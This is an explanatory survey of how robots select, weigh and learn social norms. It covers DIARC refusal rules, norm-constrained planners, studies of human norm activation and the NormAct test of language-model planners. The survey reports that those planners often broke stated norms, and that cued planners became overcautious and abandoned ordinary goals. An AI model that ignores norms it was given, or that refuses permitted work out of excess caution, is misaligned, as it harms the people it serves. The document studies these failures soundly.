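The parser and the pragmatics component turn the instruction to walk forward into want(commX, movedOneMeter(self)), where commX is the person. The supervisor rule makes the goal obligatory. The belief component has no information about danger, so it cannot derive permission to refuse, and the robot treats permission it cannot derive as not granted. It therefore adopts the goal. The action script then switches on the sonar, which detects no surface in front of the robot. The goal manager marks the goal as failed and stores the facts that there is no support ahead and that this is why the goal failed. No norm has contributed to the robot's refusal so far. The dialogue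 component looks up the stored reason, and the robot says that it cannot walk forward because there is no support ahead.

The person repeats the order in the same words, but the belief component now contains ahead(noSupport). By the edge rule, walking forward could harm the robot, so the goal is unsafe. The robot therefore has permission to leave it undone, and the goal rule no longer applies. The order never reaches the goal manager, and the sonar is not involved this time. The dialogue component searches for an explanation and finds a proof that the goal is unsafe, and the robot objects, "But, it is unsafe."

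The person says, "I will catch you," which supplies the exception in the edge rule. The rule then no longer applies, and without it no harm is possible, so the goal is not unsafe and the robot has no excuse to refuse. The robot says "okay" and walks forward at the next order.

Briggs and Scheutz give no rule for turning the promise into an exception or for checking whether the person can or will catch the robot. They also do not explain why the sonar check in the action script stops the first attempt but not the last.

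Two similar videos show the robot refusing to walk into an obstacle and refusing an order from someone without the right role. All of these are demonstrations, and the paper contains no success rates or user ratings. The programmers wrote the explanations for each kind of failure by hand. The paper proposes a later evaluation in which people would rate the robot's replies online, and another in which they would command a Nao to knock down towers of soda cans.

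### Comparing an action with known scenes

Rules like the edge rule require a designer to foresee each kind of harm. *Enabling Basic Normative HRI in a Cognitive Robotic Architecture*, a position paper from 2016, proposed that DIARC should also compare each planned action with stored scenes. In its kitchen example, the robot is about to walk up behind a person with a knife. The program scores how closely the structure of this situation matches three stories:

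| Stored scene | Similarity | Acceptable? |
|---|---|---|
| Someone sneaks up on a person and hits them with a baseball bat | 0.4465 | no |
| Someone surprises a person from behind with flowers | 0.4285 | yes |
| Someone carrying a hot saucepan warns people while passing behind them | 0.2910 | yes |

The closest match is the attack, so the robot changes its script to alert the person first. With that change, the saucepan scene matches best, and the robot may proceed. The method produces a sensible warning without any rule about knives. But the match scores for the baseball bat and the flowers differ by only 0.018. A slightly different description of the kitchen could have reversed their order, and the robot would then have approached silently.

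### Choosing norms by place and planning ahead

The goal manager's original check for forbidden actions had two limits. The list of forbidden actions applied everywhere, so a designer could not forbid photography only in washrooms. The check also considered only the next action, so a robot could take a harmless first step towards a goal that it could reach only by breaking a norm. In *An Integrated Approach to Context-Sensitive Moral Cognition in Robot Cognitive Architectures* (2021), Jackson, Li and colleagues connected DIARC to a place recogniser and a planner to remove both limits.

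The place recogniser uses a lidar, a laser scanner that measures distances in every direction and works in the dark. The recogniser divides the lidar's cloud of points into small cubes called voxels and computes several kinds of features for each one. In training, it learns how much weight to give each kind of feature and each voxel. It outputs one of a fixed set of labels, such as "corridor". The goal manager passes the label to the planner as a fact, in(corridor), together with the available actions, the known objects and the goal. When a component joins or leaves the system, the goal manager updates the planner's list of actions.

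People write the norms in advance in the form C ⇒ op(x), where C is a context and op is "forbidden", "permitted" or "obligated". The planner turns the two binding types into constraints on every step k of a plan:

- C ⇒ forbidden(x) becomes ∀k ¬(C_k ∧ x_k). At no step do C and x both hold.
- C ⇒ obligated(x) becomes ∀k ¬(C_k ∧ ¬x_k). At no step does C hold without x.

The planner then writes the problem as one logical formula, which covers the starting situation, the actions, the goal and the norms. A solver searches for values that make the formula true, and these values describe a plan. Any plan it finds obeys all the norms. If no plan exists, the solver returns an unsatisfiable core, a minimal set of clauses that cannot all be true. A core that contains a norm and an action shows that the norm blocks the action.

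In this design, conflicting norms leave the robot without a plan rather than causing a deontic explosion, and the core identifies the norms responsible.

Jackson and colleagues validated the system with four places (a corridor, a laboratory, a study room and a washroom), three actions and one norm, which forbade taking pictures in the washroom. The robot, a wheeled Clearpath Husky, was ordered to report who was in the room. It had to make a noise to get people's attention, take a picture and then report. The planner returned these three steps for every place except the washroom, where it returned a core identifying a conflict between taking a picture and being there. The old check would have let the robot make the noise before finding the conflict.

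This was another demonstration, and it was only partial. The researchers played back recorded lidar data to avoid gatherings during the COVID-19 pandemic, and the robot did not carry out the plans or put its refusal into words. The validation also includes no error rate for the place recogniser, although a wrong label would activate the wrong norms.

As written, the washroom norm rules out any step at which the robot is in the washroom and did-takepicture is true. In a planner, a fact like did-takepicture normally stays true once an action has made it true. Taken literally, the norm would therefore stop a robot from photographing the study room and then driving into the washroom. The validation could not expose this problem because none of its three actions moves the robot between rooms.

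The form of the constraints suits prohibitions better than obligations. Many obligations require something to happen at some point, but an obligation in this form requires x at every step at which C holds. Context also covers only place, not time, activity or roles.

### Authority, trust and reasons

The refusal rules became more detailed over the following years. *Transparency through Explanations and Justifications in Human-Robot Task-Based Communications* (Scheutz, Thielstrom and Abrams, 2022) reduces the conditions to four. The robot checks the speaker's authority first, then capability, obligation and conformity with norms. Each condition has its own filmed demonstration on a Nao or a PR2, a larger robot with arms that can grasp objects.

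In the demonstration of authority, a person asks the robot for a mug that belongs to someone else, Ravenna. The robot has a rule that using an object is not proper without its owner's permission. The "give" action has the precondition that using the object is proper, so the robot refuses. It generates its explanation from the conditions of the rule that blocked the action, saying that the mug is Ravenna's and that it needs her permission. This improves on the hand-written explanations of 2015 because nobody has to write a separate explanation for each new rule.

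The rules also depend on trust. A person tells a robot without rear sensors to walk backward, and it refuses because it cannot check the area behind it. When the person says the area is safe, the robot still refuses. It accepts a claim it can't verify only if it trusts the speaker, and it doesn't trust this person. Under the same principle, the Nao on the table would have had to check whether it trusted the person who promised to catch it.

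In the last demonstration, a robot holds a knife in its raised hand. When told to release the knife, the robot infers that doing so is unsafe because the knife could harm the person in front of it. Under the 2015 rules, this would have excused the robot from complying. In the 2022 version, safety is a precondition of every action, so the robot cannot release the knife, whatever the source of the goal. This effectively forbids the act, although the program still has no deontic operator to forbid it.

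Scheutz and colleagues call their methods "very limited" and note that it can be risky for the robot to be frank. If the robot tells a stranger which people it trusts, the stranger learns whom to impersonate.

### Norms that settle which object a person means

Before 2024, DIARC used norms to decide whether to act. That year, Abrams, Thierauf and Scheutz, in *Robots That Perform Norm-Based Reference Resolution*, added a component that uses norms to understand the order itself. For example, "Grab the mug" is ambiguous if one mug is clean and another is dirty. The speaker probably wants the clean one when cooking and the dirty one when washing up.

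Given the word "mug", a DIARC component first lists every object that fits and then removes those that a norm excludes. It stores the norms in Prolog, a programming language for logical rules, as prohibitions and prescriptions. These follow templates with four slots: action, object, setting and context. The templates cover 20 combinations. One rule prohibits touching an object that belongs to someone else, but only if the object is not a danger, a condition written as not(isDanger(Object)). The robot may therefore move someone else's cup of hot coffee if it is about to fall off the table.

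Prolog treats a statement as false if it cannot prove it, so the robot can assume there is no danger without having to prove it, as standard deontic logic would require. But the robot will also assume there is no danger when it has failed to notice one.

In a few demonstrations, a Fetch robot, which has one arm on a mobile base, picked the right mug. The researchers set the context by hand. They also ran an online study of how 54 people interpret such scenes. In it, 98.1 per cent expected a café guest to reach for his own mug, and 88.8 per cent expected him to grab another guest's mug if it was about to fall. When the scene showed a person cleaning a kitchen, 81.4 per cent expected the person to reach for a dirty mug.

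People agree less when the scenes are more crowded. In *Where Norms and References Collide*, Abrams, Eskandari Miandoab and colleagues (2026) showed 210 participants written scenes with five to seven objects each. Of 120 scenes, they kept the 51 in which the object predicted by the norm won or tied for the most votes. Even in these, the share of answers that named only this object ranged from 31.1 to 64.7 per cent, depending on the norm, partly because participants could tick several objects. The share was 58.6 per cent for "Serve with clean things" and below 42 per cent for norms about dealing with hazards first.

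The researchers generated 9,000 variants of the 51 scenes to test language models. The models were inconsistent even between nearly identical scenes, especially when norms were unstated or in conflict. The test measured language models, not DIARC, but it supports the laboratory's case for keeping norms in a separate store of rules. The votes show that writing those rules is also hard, because a designer who encodes "hazards first" as a strict rule will often contradict the person giving the order.

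### Reading facts from a trained policy

All of these checks depend on DIARC tracking what the robot is doing. When a trained policy moves the arm, the steps are hidden in a neural network. In *Probing a Vision-Language-Action Model for Symbolic States*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2025) tried to recover these steps from OpenVLA, a trained policy with seven billion parameters.

Lu and colleagues used linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a network's internal activity. If h is the list of 4,096 numbers in one layer of OpenVLA, a probe computes σ(Wh + b), where W and b are learned weights and σ squeezes each result into the range from 0 to 1. Each output stands for one fact, such as on(bowl, plate) or grasped(bowl). They trained two probes for each of 33 layers, one for facts about objects and one for facts about the action.

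The training and test data came from 50 successful runs in a simulator, in which the arm picked up a black bowl and put it on a plate. The probes were right more than 90 per cent of the time in most layers. The researchers had expected facts about objects to appear in earlier layers than facts about actions, but found no such pattern.

These results were measured on an easy case. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that the objects hardly varied between tasks. They removed only facts that were true in less than 1 or more than 99 per cent of frames. A fact that is false in 95 per cent of frames would stay in, and a probe that always predicted "false" for it would be right 95 per cent of the time. The data also contain no failed runs, although a monitor matters most when something goes wrong.

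In the combined system, DIARC sends the instruction to OpenVLA and receives the probes' outputs as beliefs while the arm moves. It could then detect contradictions, such as a bowl being both on the plate and in the drawer. The system contains no norms, and the researchers leave intervention to future work. But the beliefs have the form that DIARC's rules need. One of them, should-move-towards(object), describes where the arm is about to go. With a reliable probe for a reader's bag, DIARC could apply a rule against touching other people's property and stop the arm before it reached the bag.

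### The library robot under DIARC's rules

A designer could add the quiet norm to the 2015 rules in the same way as safety: if the robot is in a library and φ requires a loud voice, then per(a, ¬φ). The warning norm needs a new rule, danger ⇒ obl(self, warned), because the existing rules create obligations only when somebody wants something.

When the shelf starts to fall, the robot derives both that it is obligated to warn the reader and that it is permitted not to. This conflict does not let it derive arbitrary conclusions. But the goal rule lets any permission not to act override the obligation to act, so the robot keeps quiet as the shelf falls. The designer has to make danger an exception to the norm of keeping quiet, as Abrams, Thierauf and Scheutz do for the norm about touching.

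In the 2021 planner, the quiet norm is easy to write as in(library) ⇒ forbidden(loud). If the planner also has the norm danger ⇒ obligated(warn), the robot has no plan when the shelf falls, because a warning has to be loud. The unsatisfiable core would show the designer which two norms conflict, which is useful in testing but too late to help the reader in the library. Adding the same exception for danger to the quiet norm solves the problem.

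The 2015 rules need another role to express the book norm, because a reader is not the robot's supervisor. A rule could oblige the robot to fulfill a reader's request for a book, but it would have no deadline. In the planner, requested ⇒ obligated(delivered) fails at the first step, because the reader has requested the book and the robot has not yet delivered it. Delivery works as a goal, which only has to be true at the end of the plan. The planning language, PDDL3, also has an operator for "within a given time", but the 2021 system translates norms only into conditions that must hold at every step.

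## How a setting selects the norms that apply

The DIARC planner of 2021 chose its norms only by the kind of room the robot was in, but people respond to much more. Sarathy, Scheutz and colleagues (2017), in *Mental Representations and Computational Modeling of Context-Specific Human Norm Systems*, describe someone whose phone rings in a library. The person answers, whispers "hold on", leaves the building and takes the call outside in a normal voice. The person has applied a norm to answer the phone, a norm against phone calls in libraries and a permission to whisper there briefly. Other norms the person knows, such as those for swimming pools, do not come to mind.

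A robot with many stored norms has to select the ones that apply in its current setting, a process called norm activation. In 2017 Malle, Scheutz and the psychologist Joseph Austerweil proposed that people store norms in a network and that a setting activates part of it. Experiments with photographs of everyday scenes tested parts of this proposal.

### What people list and what they recognise

Sarathy and colleagues summarise two of these experiments. In the generation study, 100 people each looked at four pictures from a set of eight: a library, a jogging path, a restaurant, a public bathroom, a beach, a cave, a boardroom and a vegetable harvest. They had 60 seconds per picture to type as many actions as they could. Depending on the group, they listed what one is allowed to do there, not allowed to do, or supposed to do. These were the most frequent permissions for the library:

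| Permitted action | Average position in people's lists | Share of people who listed it |
|---|---|---|
| reading | 2.1 | 84% |
| studying | 1.8 | 68% |
| sitting | 3.1 | 47% |
| borrowing books | 4.4 | 47% |
| using computers | 5.3 | 32% |
| learning | 6.0 | 32% |
| being quiet | 7.5 | 32% |

If the order had been random, the average position would have been 4.2, so the most widely shared answers also tended to come first. Being quiet came late, probably because people do not think of silence as something a library allows them to do.

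In the detection study, 360 people again saw four scenes each, drawn from the same set, and judged 14 actions per scene. Seven actions were "local", meaning people in the generation study had often listed them for that scene. The other seven were "imported" from the lists for other scenes. For the library, the imported actions included eating (from the beach), running (from the jogging path) and talking (from the restaurant).

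Participants accepted 97.2 per cent of local actions as permitted, but only 66.1 per cent of imported ones. The difference was larger for the library (99 against 43 per cent) than for the jogging path (99 against 75 per cent). Participants took about 1.1 seconds on average to accept a local action.

The two methods give very different estimates of how much people agree. Only 32 per cent listed "using computers" for the library, yet almost everyone accepted the local actions when asked about them directly. A designer who used only open questions would therefore underestimate agreement. The designer would also overestimate how specific norms are to their settings, since people accepted about two thirds of the actions from other settings.

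### Prohibitions work differently

Malle, Austerweil and colleagues (2021), in *Cognitive Properties of Norm Representations*, reported studies with the same eight scenes and nearly the same design, and compared the three deontic types. They and the earlier papers all measured how many norms belong to only one scene, but they counted in different ways:

| Source | Norms counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
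| Sarathy and colleagues, 2017 | seven most frequent permissions per scene | 5 of 56 appeared in more than one scene |
| Malle and colleagues, 2019 | obligations that people mentioned | 95% applied to one scene only |
| Malle and colleagues, 2021 | ten most frequent norms of each type per scene | unique to one scene: 87.5% of obligations, 82.5% of permissions, 48.8% of prohibitions |

Part of the disagreement is arithmetic. In the 2021 count, five obligations each appeared in two scenes, filling ten of the 80 places. The other 70, or 87.5 per cent, were unique to one scene. If the five repeated permissions of 2017 also appeared in two scenes each, they filled ten of 56 places, and the unique share would be 82 per cent, almost the same as in 2021.

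The low figure for prohibitions reflects a real difference. People also listed fewer prohibitions than obligations (4.95 against 6.37 per scene) and agreed on them less. In the recognition task, people accepted local obligations faster than imported ones (1,087 against 1,330 milliseconds), as if the picture had already brought the local ones to mind. But they accepted local prohibitions more slowly than imported ones (1,522 against 1,374 milliseconds).

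Malle and colleagues suggest that a setting activates obligations and permissions directly, while a prohibition usually comes to mind only when someone considers the forbidden act. Someone arriving at a beach would waste effort by recalling everything they must not do there. No beach needs an explicit rule against murder, but some need one against nudity because other beaches allow it.

A robot could copy this division of labour by loading its obligations when it enters a room and looking up prohibitions as its planner generates actions, but it would need a longer list of prohibitions than people do. People can leave many prohibitions unstated because the forbidden acts never occur to them, whereas a planner may generate any action that leads to its goal.

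### The norm network

Malle and colleagues described the proposed network in 2019. Each node pairs an instruction to act with a number for how strongly the community demands it. The value of an edge between two nodes is the probability that the same setting activates both. If "speak quietly" and "put books back" are active together in 60 of 100 settings, the value of their edge is 0.6.

They expect such a network to have a core of widely shared or important norms and a periphery of weaker ones. They also expect a tight cluster for each kind of setting, with a few norms linking the clusters. "Speak quietly" could link the library to the hospital and the theatre. A single number per edge leaves out a useful asymmetry between norms. Putting books back nearly always goes with speaking quietly, but speaking quietly often occurs where there are no books to put back.

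The evidence for this structure is thin. People tended to list more widely shared norms earlier, but the correlation in the 2021 paper was weak (r = −0.26), and a plain ranked list for each scene would produce the same correlation. Malle and colleagues acknowledge that they have no direct evidence yet of how the mind organises norms.

A follow-up study provided evidence that norms are not just word associations. Researchers asked some people what a scene brought to mind rather than what one should do in it. For a restaurant scene, only one of the ten most frequent obligations matched any of the ten most frequent associations. Tables and chairs are closely associated, but they have different norms, since people are expected to eat at the table and sit on the chair. A designer therefore cannot build a norm network by copying a network of related words.

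### From the scene to the norms

A network still needs a way to activate the right nodes. The 2017 proposal contains two models of how this could happen, and Malle and colleagues set them out again in 2019.

In the context-first model, the agent collects features of its surroundings until one context is much more likely than the others. It then activates all the norms stored for that context. The agent can recognize a context even when some expected features are missing. For example, it can identify a library without seeing a librarian if enough other features fit.

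In the feature model, individual features of a setting activate norms directly, without the agent ever deciding what kind of place it is in. A chair activates norms about chairs, someone else's phone activates norms about other people's property, and a person giving a speech activates the norm to listen. The set of active norms is right as long as the usual features occur together, as they mostly do in real places.

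The photographs cannot decide between these models because each one shows both a recognisable place and its typical objects. A mixed setting separates them better. Suppose the library robot comes across a party among the shelves, with music and drinks. A robot using the context-first model might store these probabilities, invented for the example:

| Feature | Probability in an ordinary library | Probability at a party |
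|---|---|---|
| bookshelves | 0.95 | 0.10 |
| people holding drinks | 0.05 | 0.90 |
| loud music | 0.01 | 0.70 |

The robot works in a library, so it starts with a probability of 0.9 for "library" and 0.1 for "party". If it treats the features as independent, it can multiply the numbers for each context:

- **Library:** 0.9 × 0.95 × 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0004
- **Party:** 0.1 × 0.10 × 0.90 × 0.70 = 0.0063

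The probability of a party is about 94 per cent, so the robot loads the party norms and drops the library norms, including any about keeping drinks away from books. When the song ends, the last factors become 0.99 and 0.30, the scores change to 0.042 and 0.0027, and the probability of an ordinary library becomes 94 per cent. The robot may then return to the library norms and ask the guests to be quiet until the next song starts.

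A designer could add "party in a library" as a separate context. But ten places and ten kinds of event make a hundred combinations, and somebody would have to supply norms for each.

In the feature model, the shelves still activate the norms about books. They also activate "speak quietly", while the music activates "speak up so that people can hear you". The robot can at least detect this norm conflict, but activation alone doesn't resolve it.

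People can tell which norms apply because they know the library's staff have allowed the party, a fact that no single object in the room reveals. Malle and colleagues suggest that combining the two models could help. The robot would infer a context from a few norms activated by salient features, then use that context to predict further norms, which it could test by watching people. If the robot expects silence and hears the librarian shouting over the music, it has good reason to doubt that the quiet norm applies tonight.

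### Norms in named bundles

Engineers can also avoid part of the problem by storing norms in bundles and letting a person choose the bundle. *Norms, Institutions, and Robots* (Tomic, Pecora and Saffiotti, 2018) calls such a bundle an institution. It consists of roles, actions, objects (called artifacts) and norms that connect them. In a trading institution, for example, must(buyer, pay, payment) obliges the buyer to pay, and another norm requires payment before the buyer receives the goods. A further norm limits how many agents can have each role.

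A separate mapping, called the grounding, links an institution to the particular robots, people and rooms that the institution itself leaves unspecified. When children play football in a meadow, they ground the goalposts in two trees and the role of goalkeeper in one child. A team of robots can use the same institution with a different grounding.

The method includes two checks. A grounding is admissible if every agent can carry out the duties of its role and each role has the right number of agents. A course of events adheres to the institution if it satisfies all the norms. Tomic and colleagues illustrate this with a small humanoid robot that gives cash to a woman named Sally. The exchange counts as trade if she gives the robot a battery in return, but not if she gives the cash back, because the grounding specifies the battery as the goods.

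The researchers tested the method with a children's game in a laboratory flat. A runner has to visit letters marked on the floor and say a word beginning with each one, while a catcher follows. One of the two robots could drive to any letter, so it could be the runner. The other could only follow whoever carried the tag reader, using a signal from tags in the floor, which was enough for a catcher. A planner generated a plan that obeyed the norms, and the robots carried it out. To let a child replace the first robot, the researchers only had to change one entry in the grounding.

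As written, the formula for "must" is weaker than the rules of the game because it requires only that the agent perform the behaviour at least once. A runner fulfils its obligation by saying a single word, and the catcher fulfils its obligation to "catch" as soon as it starts following.

In this test, the researchers supplied the institution and the grounding. They list recognising which institution is under way as a separate problem, which they do not solve. They also leave open how institutions combine, although they note that children playing a game at school must still follow the school's norms. A party in a library similarly places one institution inside another, and the 2018 method does not determine which has priority if the robot belongs to both.

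### Learning when a norm switches on

*A Computational Framework for Norm-Aware Reasoning in Autonomous Systems* (Krishnamoorthy, 2019), a master's thesis at Carnegie Mellon University, uses people's judgements to learn when each norm applies. In earlier experiments, people had rated the priority of each type of norm in household scenarios from 1 to 7. The thesis turns these ratings into a decision tree. Each node is a question about the situation, and each leaf contains a priority for every norm. A norm is active if its priority is above a threshold.

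The program chooses the questions by how well they separate the ratings. For each possible question, it computes how far the ratings in each resulting group lie from the group's mean, squares these distances and adds them up. It picks the question with the lowest total. Suppose people had rated the quiet norm in four library scenarios:

| | No danger | Danger |
|---|---|---|
| Reading hour | 7 | 1 |
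| Party | 3 | 1 |

Splitting on danger first gives the groups {7, 3} and {1, 1}, with a total error of 8. Splitting on the party first gives {7, 1} and {3, 1}, with a total error of 20. The tree therefore splits on danger first, and on the party only if there is no danger.

On the real data, which described each scenario by 11 features, the tree also checked for danger first. In safe situations, it next checked the robot's task and, for cleaning, the number of people present. In dangerous situations, it next checked the location. For private rooms such as the bedroom, it then checked whether there was an emergency, presumably because an emergency can override privacy.

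The tree also stores priorities at its intermediate nodes, for cases in which the robot has no time to check the next fact or cannot observe it. If the library robot knows that there is no danger but can't tell whether a party is on, it averages 7 and 3 to get a priority of 5. This is above the threshold of 4, so the robot stays quiet.

When the robot meets something that is not in the tree, it substitutes the most similar thing in the tree, judging similarity by which other features each thing has appeared with. In the thesis's example, a guest is cooking in the kitchen, but the robot has only seen its owner cook there, so it applies the norms for the owner. This is risky because, as Krishnamoorthy notes, the presence of a guest, a stranger or an owner can activate different norms in the same place.

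The tests used a simulation built on the computer game Minecraft. A fire starts on a stove as a child enters the kitchen. If the child approaches the fire, the robot leads the child away before putting out the fire. Otherwise it puts out the fire first. The simulator supplied the facts as symbols, so the robot did not have to recognise a fire or a child from camera images. Further tests measured memory use and search time on randomly generated scenarios, and the tree did far better than a plain table. These tests did not measure how well the tree predicts people's ratings of new situations.

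A tree can handle the party in the library if somebody has rated that combination or one close to it. It also provides an explanation without extra work, because the questions on the path to a leaf are the reasons for activating the norm.

### Finding the norm in a picture

In 2019 Malle and colleagues wrote that machines could classify objects, but that the relations that define a context, such as who does what in which role and place, were "currently out of reach". That was reasonable at the time, but general-purpose models can now produce a plan from an image and an instruction, and researchers can test directly whether such a model selects the right norm.

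Zhao, Song and colleagues (2026) built 550 simulated scenes for *NormAct*, 50 for each of 11 everyday tasks. The planner receives a first-person image, a map that labels the objects, a list of available actions and an ordinary goal, such as reaching a bin across the road. It can achieve the goal with or without obeying a norm, in this case using the crosswalk. The goal doesn't mention the norm, but the image contains the evidence for it.

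Zhao and colleagues ran GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Pro on every scene in three versions. In one, the planner received no cue about norms. In another, it received a category cue, such as "Please follow traffic rules." In the last, it received the specific norm, to use the crosswalk. Averaged over the three models, the results were as follows:

| Cue | Obeyed the norm | Obeyed it and achieved the goal | Failed because it missed the norm | Failed by sacrificing the norm or the goal |
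|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.7% | 20.3% | 47.3% | 6.8% |
| Category | 43.9% | 34.5% | 32.8% | 18.0% |
| Specific norm | 63.8% | 50.6% | 12.5% | 21.9% |

Without a cue, the planners achieved the goal in 67.4 per cent of trials, so they were much better at completing the task than at following the norm. Stating the norm raised compliance by 39 percentage points (first row versus last), which is roughly the share of trials in which a planner could follow the norm but had not activated it. In another 36 per cent of trials, the planners broke the norm even when it was stated. About half of the improvement came from the category cue alone, so a general reminder was often enough for a planner to find the specific norm.

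Compliance differed greatly between tasks, which the averages don't show. No planner returned a mop to its place or washed a used bowl without a cue, although the planners achieved the goals in over 60 per cent of these trials. Both norms require another step after the goal is complete. When planners were given the specific norm, compliance rose to 50.0 per cent for the mop and 42.7 per cent for the bowl. Compliance with the norm of keeping out of someone's bedroom rose from 0.7 to 71.3 per cent.

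Activating a norm can also make a planner too cautious. In one task, a lost robot has to ask for directions without interrupting a conversation, and someone else nearby is free to talk. Stating the norm raised compliance from 68.7 to 92.7 per cent, but the share of trials in which the planner both obeyed the norm and achieved its goal fell from 56.0 to 42.7 per cent. In half of the trials, it now obeyed the norm but did not achieve its goal.

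The last two columns of the table are less certain than the others. A language model assigned the causes of failure, and a human reviewer who could see its answers agreed with 97 of 120.

Zhao and colleagues also gave Gemini 3 Pro five general norms retrieved from NormBank, a collection of more than 150,000 entries, but this raised its compliance only from 21.6 to 24.5 per cent. Giving it a written description of the relevant parts of the scene raised compliance to 67.1 per cent, nearly as high as the 70.4 per cent it reached when given the norm itself. They conclude that the model mainly needs help identifying the relevant evidence and already has enough general knowledge of norms.

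The comparison supports this conclusion, but it favours the descriptions. People wrote them and chose which facts to include, and choosing the relevant facts is already a large part of activation. The bedroom description even includes the hint "You need to consider whether you should enter". Nobody checked whether the retrieved norms fitted the scenes, so the poor result may be partly due to the search.

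A small model, NormPredictor, takes the image as input and gives the planner a cue, much like a recogniser in the context-first model. It identified the right norm in 67.3 per cent of scenes and raised Gemini's compliance to 50.2 per cent. Its 1,100 training images differed from the test images but covered the same 11 tasks, so it learned to recognise 11 known norms in new images. It has not been tested on other norms.

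All the scenes are synthetic and short, and each has one norm that the researchers selected in advance. None resembles the party in the library, which is difficult because several norms apply and some of them should not.

### Triggers for the library norms

The three library norms need different triggers. The quiet norm depends on the place and what is happening there, so the context-first model works for it on an ordinary day and a learned tree works on the evening of a party.

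The warning norm applies in every setting. In the context-first model, a designer would have to include it in the bundle for every context, and a robot that did not recognize the library might not apply it. The feature model is safer here, because a toppling shelf activates the norm anywhere. A tree that checks for danger first has the same advantage.

The book norm depends on the robot's role and on an event. In an institution, it could be written as must(librarian, bring, requestedBook), and the grounding would assign the robot the role of librarian. If the library later uses the robot only for cleaning, changing the grounding removes the duty. Tomic and colleagues let designers define new kinds of norm with deadlines, so the norm could include the ten-minute limit.

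Switching the book norm off is harder. Krishnamoorthy's robot searches its tree at every time step and treats a norm as inactive whenever its activation condition is false. If that condition is "a reader is asking for a book", the obligation disappears as soon as the reader stops speaking. For the obligation to last until the reader gets the book, the condition has to be "a reader has asked for a book and has not received it".

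## Norms with degrees of strength and certainty

A robot can select the right norms for a setting and still have poor evidence for them. Someone new to libraries might see readers whispering beside a "No talking" sign while a group talks loudly at the checkout desk, and could conclude either that talking is forbidden or that it is permitted. In *Learning Behavioral Norms in Uncertain and Changing Contexts*, Sarathy, Scheutz and Malle (2017) give each norm two numbers that represent how well the evidence supports it.

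### Belief and plausibility

A single probability cannot distinguish evenly split evidence from no evidence. A robot might assign a probability of 0.5 to talking being forbidden because 50 of the 100 people it asked said yes, or because it has asked nobody. Dempster-Shafer theory, a mathematical theory of evidence, represents these two cases differently.

It starts from a set of possibilities of which exactly one is true, here "talking is forbidden" and "talking is not forbidden". The robot distributes a total weight of 1, called mass, over them. It can also leave some mass uncommitted by assigning it to the whole set. Suppose it assigns 0.3 to "forbidden", 0.4 to "not forbidden" and leaves 0.3 uncommitted:

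- **Belief** in a statement is the mass that supports it. For "forbidden" this is 0.3.
- **Plausibility** is 1 minus the belief in the opposite, here 1 − 0.4 = 0.6.

The two numbers form the uncertainty interval [0.3, 0.6]. With no evidence, the interval is [0, 1], and plentiful, evenly split evidence shrinks it towards [0.5, 0.5].

Sarathy and colleagues write the context below the deontic operator and the interval above it. On one line, their five library examples look like this:

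| Norm | Interval | Centre | Width |
|---|---|---|---|
| O(quiet \| library) | [0.9, 1] | 0.95 | 0.10 |
| P(reading \| library) | [0.8, 0.95] | 0.875 | 0.15 |
| F(yelling \| library) | [0.9, 1] | 0.95 | 0.10 |
| O(talking \| library) | [0, 0.3] | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| F(talking \| library) | [0.3, 0.6] | 0.45 | 0.30 |

The centre of each interval estimates how certain it is that the norm applies, and a narrow interval means a lot of evidence. Here the intervals make it almost certain that the robot must be quiet and fairly certain that it has no duty to talk, but they leave open whether talking is forbidden. The intervals for the duty to talk and the ban on talking both have a width of 0.3, so by Sarathy and colleagues' own definition the evidence on both questions is equally good, although they call the first interval narrow and the second wide.

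An interval of [0, 0.3] for the duty to talk means that there is probably no such duty. It does not mean that the duty is weak, because the interval does not measure a norm's strength.

### Learning from reports

The robot starts at [0, 1] and adjusts the interval after each report, which can be an answer, a sign or an observed action:

- new belief = p1 × old belief + p2 × belief given the new report
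- new plausibility = p1 × old plausibility + p2 × plausibility given the new report

The weights p1 and p2 add up to 1 and balance earlier knowledge against the new report. After a clear "yes", the belief and plausibility given the report are both 1. After a clear "no", both are 0. Suppose the library robot asks whether whispering is permitted, with p1 = 0.8 and p2 = 0.2:

| Report | Belief | Plausibility |
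|---|---|---|
| none yet | 0 | 1 |
| yes | 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.20 | 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 1 = 1 |
| yes | 0.8 × 0.20 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.36 | 1 |
| yes | 0.8 × 0.36 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.488 | 1 |
| no | 0.8 × 0.488 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.39 | 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.80 |

With fixed weights, every clear report multiplies the width by p1, so four reports always leave a width of 0.8⁴ = 0.41, even if people disagree. The order of the reports also matters. If the "no" had come first, the robot would have ended at [0.49, 0.90]. Giving recent reports more weight helps when a library changes its rules, but it also lets one unusual report at the end of the day shift the result.

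Sarathy and colleagues tested the algorithm on people's answers from the picture experiments described in the previous section. Two simulated agents moved from a library into a boardroom and learned which actions were permitted in each. Agent 1's location was always certain, but Agent 2's was uncertain near the boardroom door, so Agent 2 counted the reports from there towards both places.

| Permission | People who said yes | Agent 1 | Agent 2 |
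|---|---|---|---|
| talking, library | 42% | [0.27, 0.64] | [0.57, 0.78] |
| talking, boardroom | 100% | [0.62, 1.0] | [0.69, 0.91] |
| walking, library | 91% | [0.57, 0.94] | [0.45, 0.67] |
| walking, boardroom | 32% | [0.21, 0.57] | [0.33, 0.55] |

The experiment had data for ten permissions. Agent 1's intervals contained the true share of "yes" answers for all ten, while Agent 2's missed it for six. Most of Agent 2's intervals were narrower than Agent 1's because Agent 2 counted some reports twice. Its confusion about the place made its estimates more confident and less accurate. It would have treated talking in the library as probably permitted.

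Agent 1's ten intervals all had widths between 0.36 and 0.38, even though people were unanimous about some actions and almost evenly split on others. Sarathy and colleagues attribute the remaining uncertainty to imperfect agreement among people, but the similar widths suggest that it comes from the number of reports instead. The method does handle missing data well. Nobody had judged whether one may use a computer in the boardroom, and Agent 1's interval for that action stayed at [0, 1].

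The algorithm learns obligations, prohibitions and permissions separately, so nothing stops a robot from becoming nearly certain that an action is both obligatory and forbidden. It also treats every combination of yes and no answers as a separate possibility, so six norms produce 64 combinations and 14 produce 16,384.

### Pepper asks what it may do

Ayub and Wagner (2020), in *What am I allowed to do here?*, used the notation on Pepper, a wheeled humanoid robot. They drove it to ten places on the Penn State campus, two each of bathrooms, classrooms, libraries, offices and kitchens. At each, Pepper filmed its surroundings and either named the type of room or classified it as new. It was right about four of the five new types and four of the five familiar ones.

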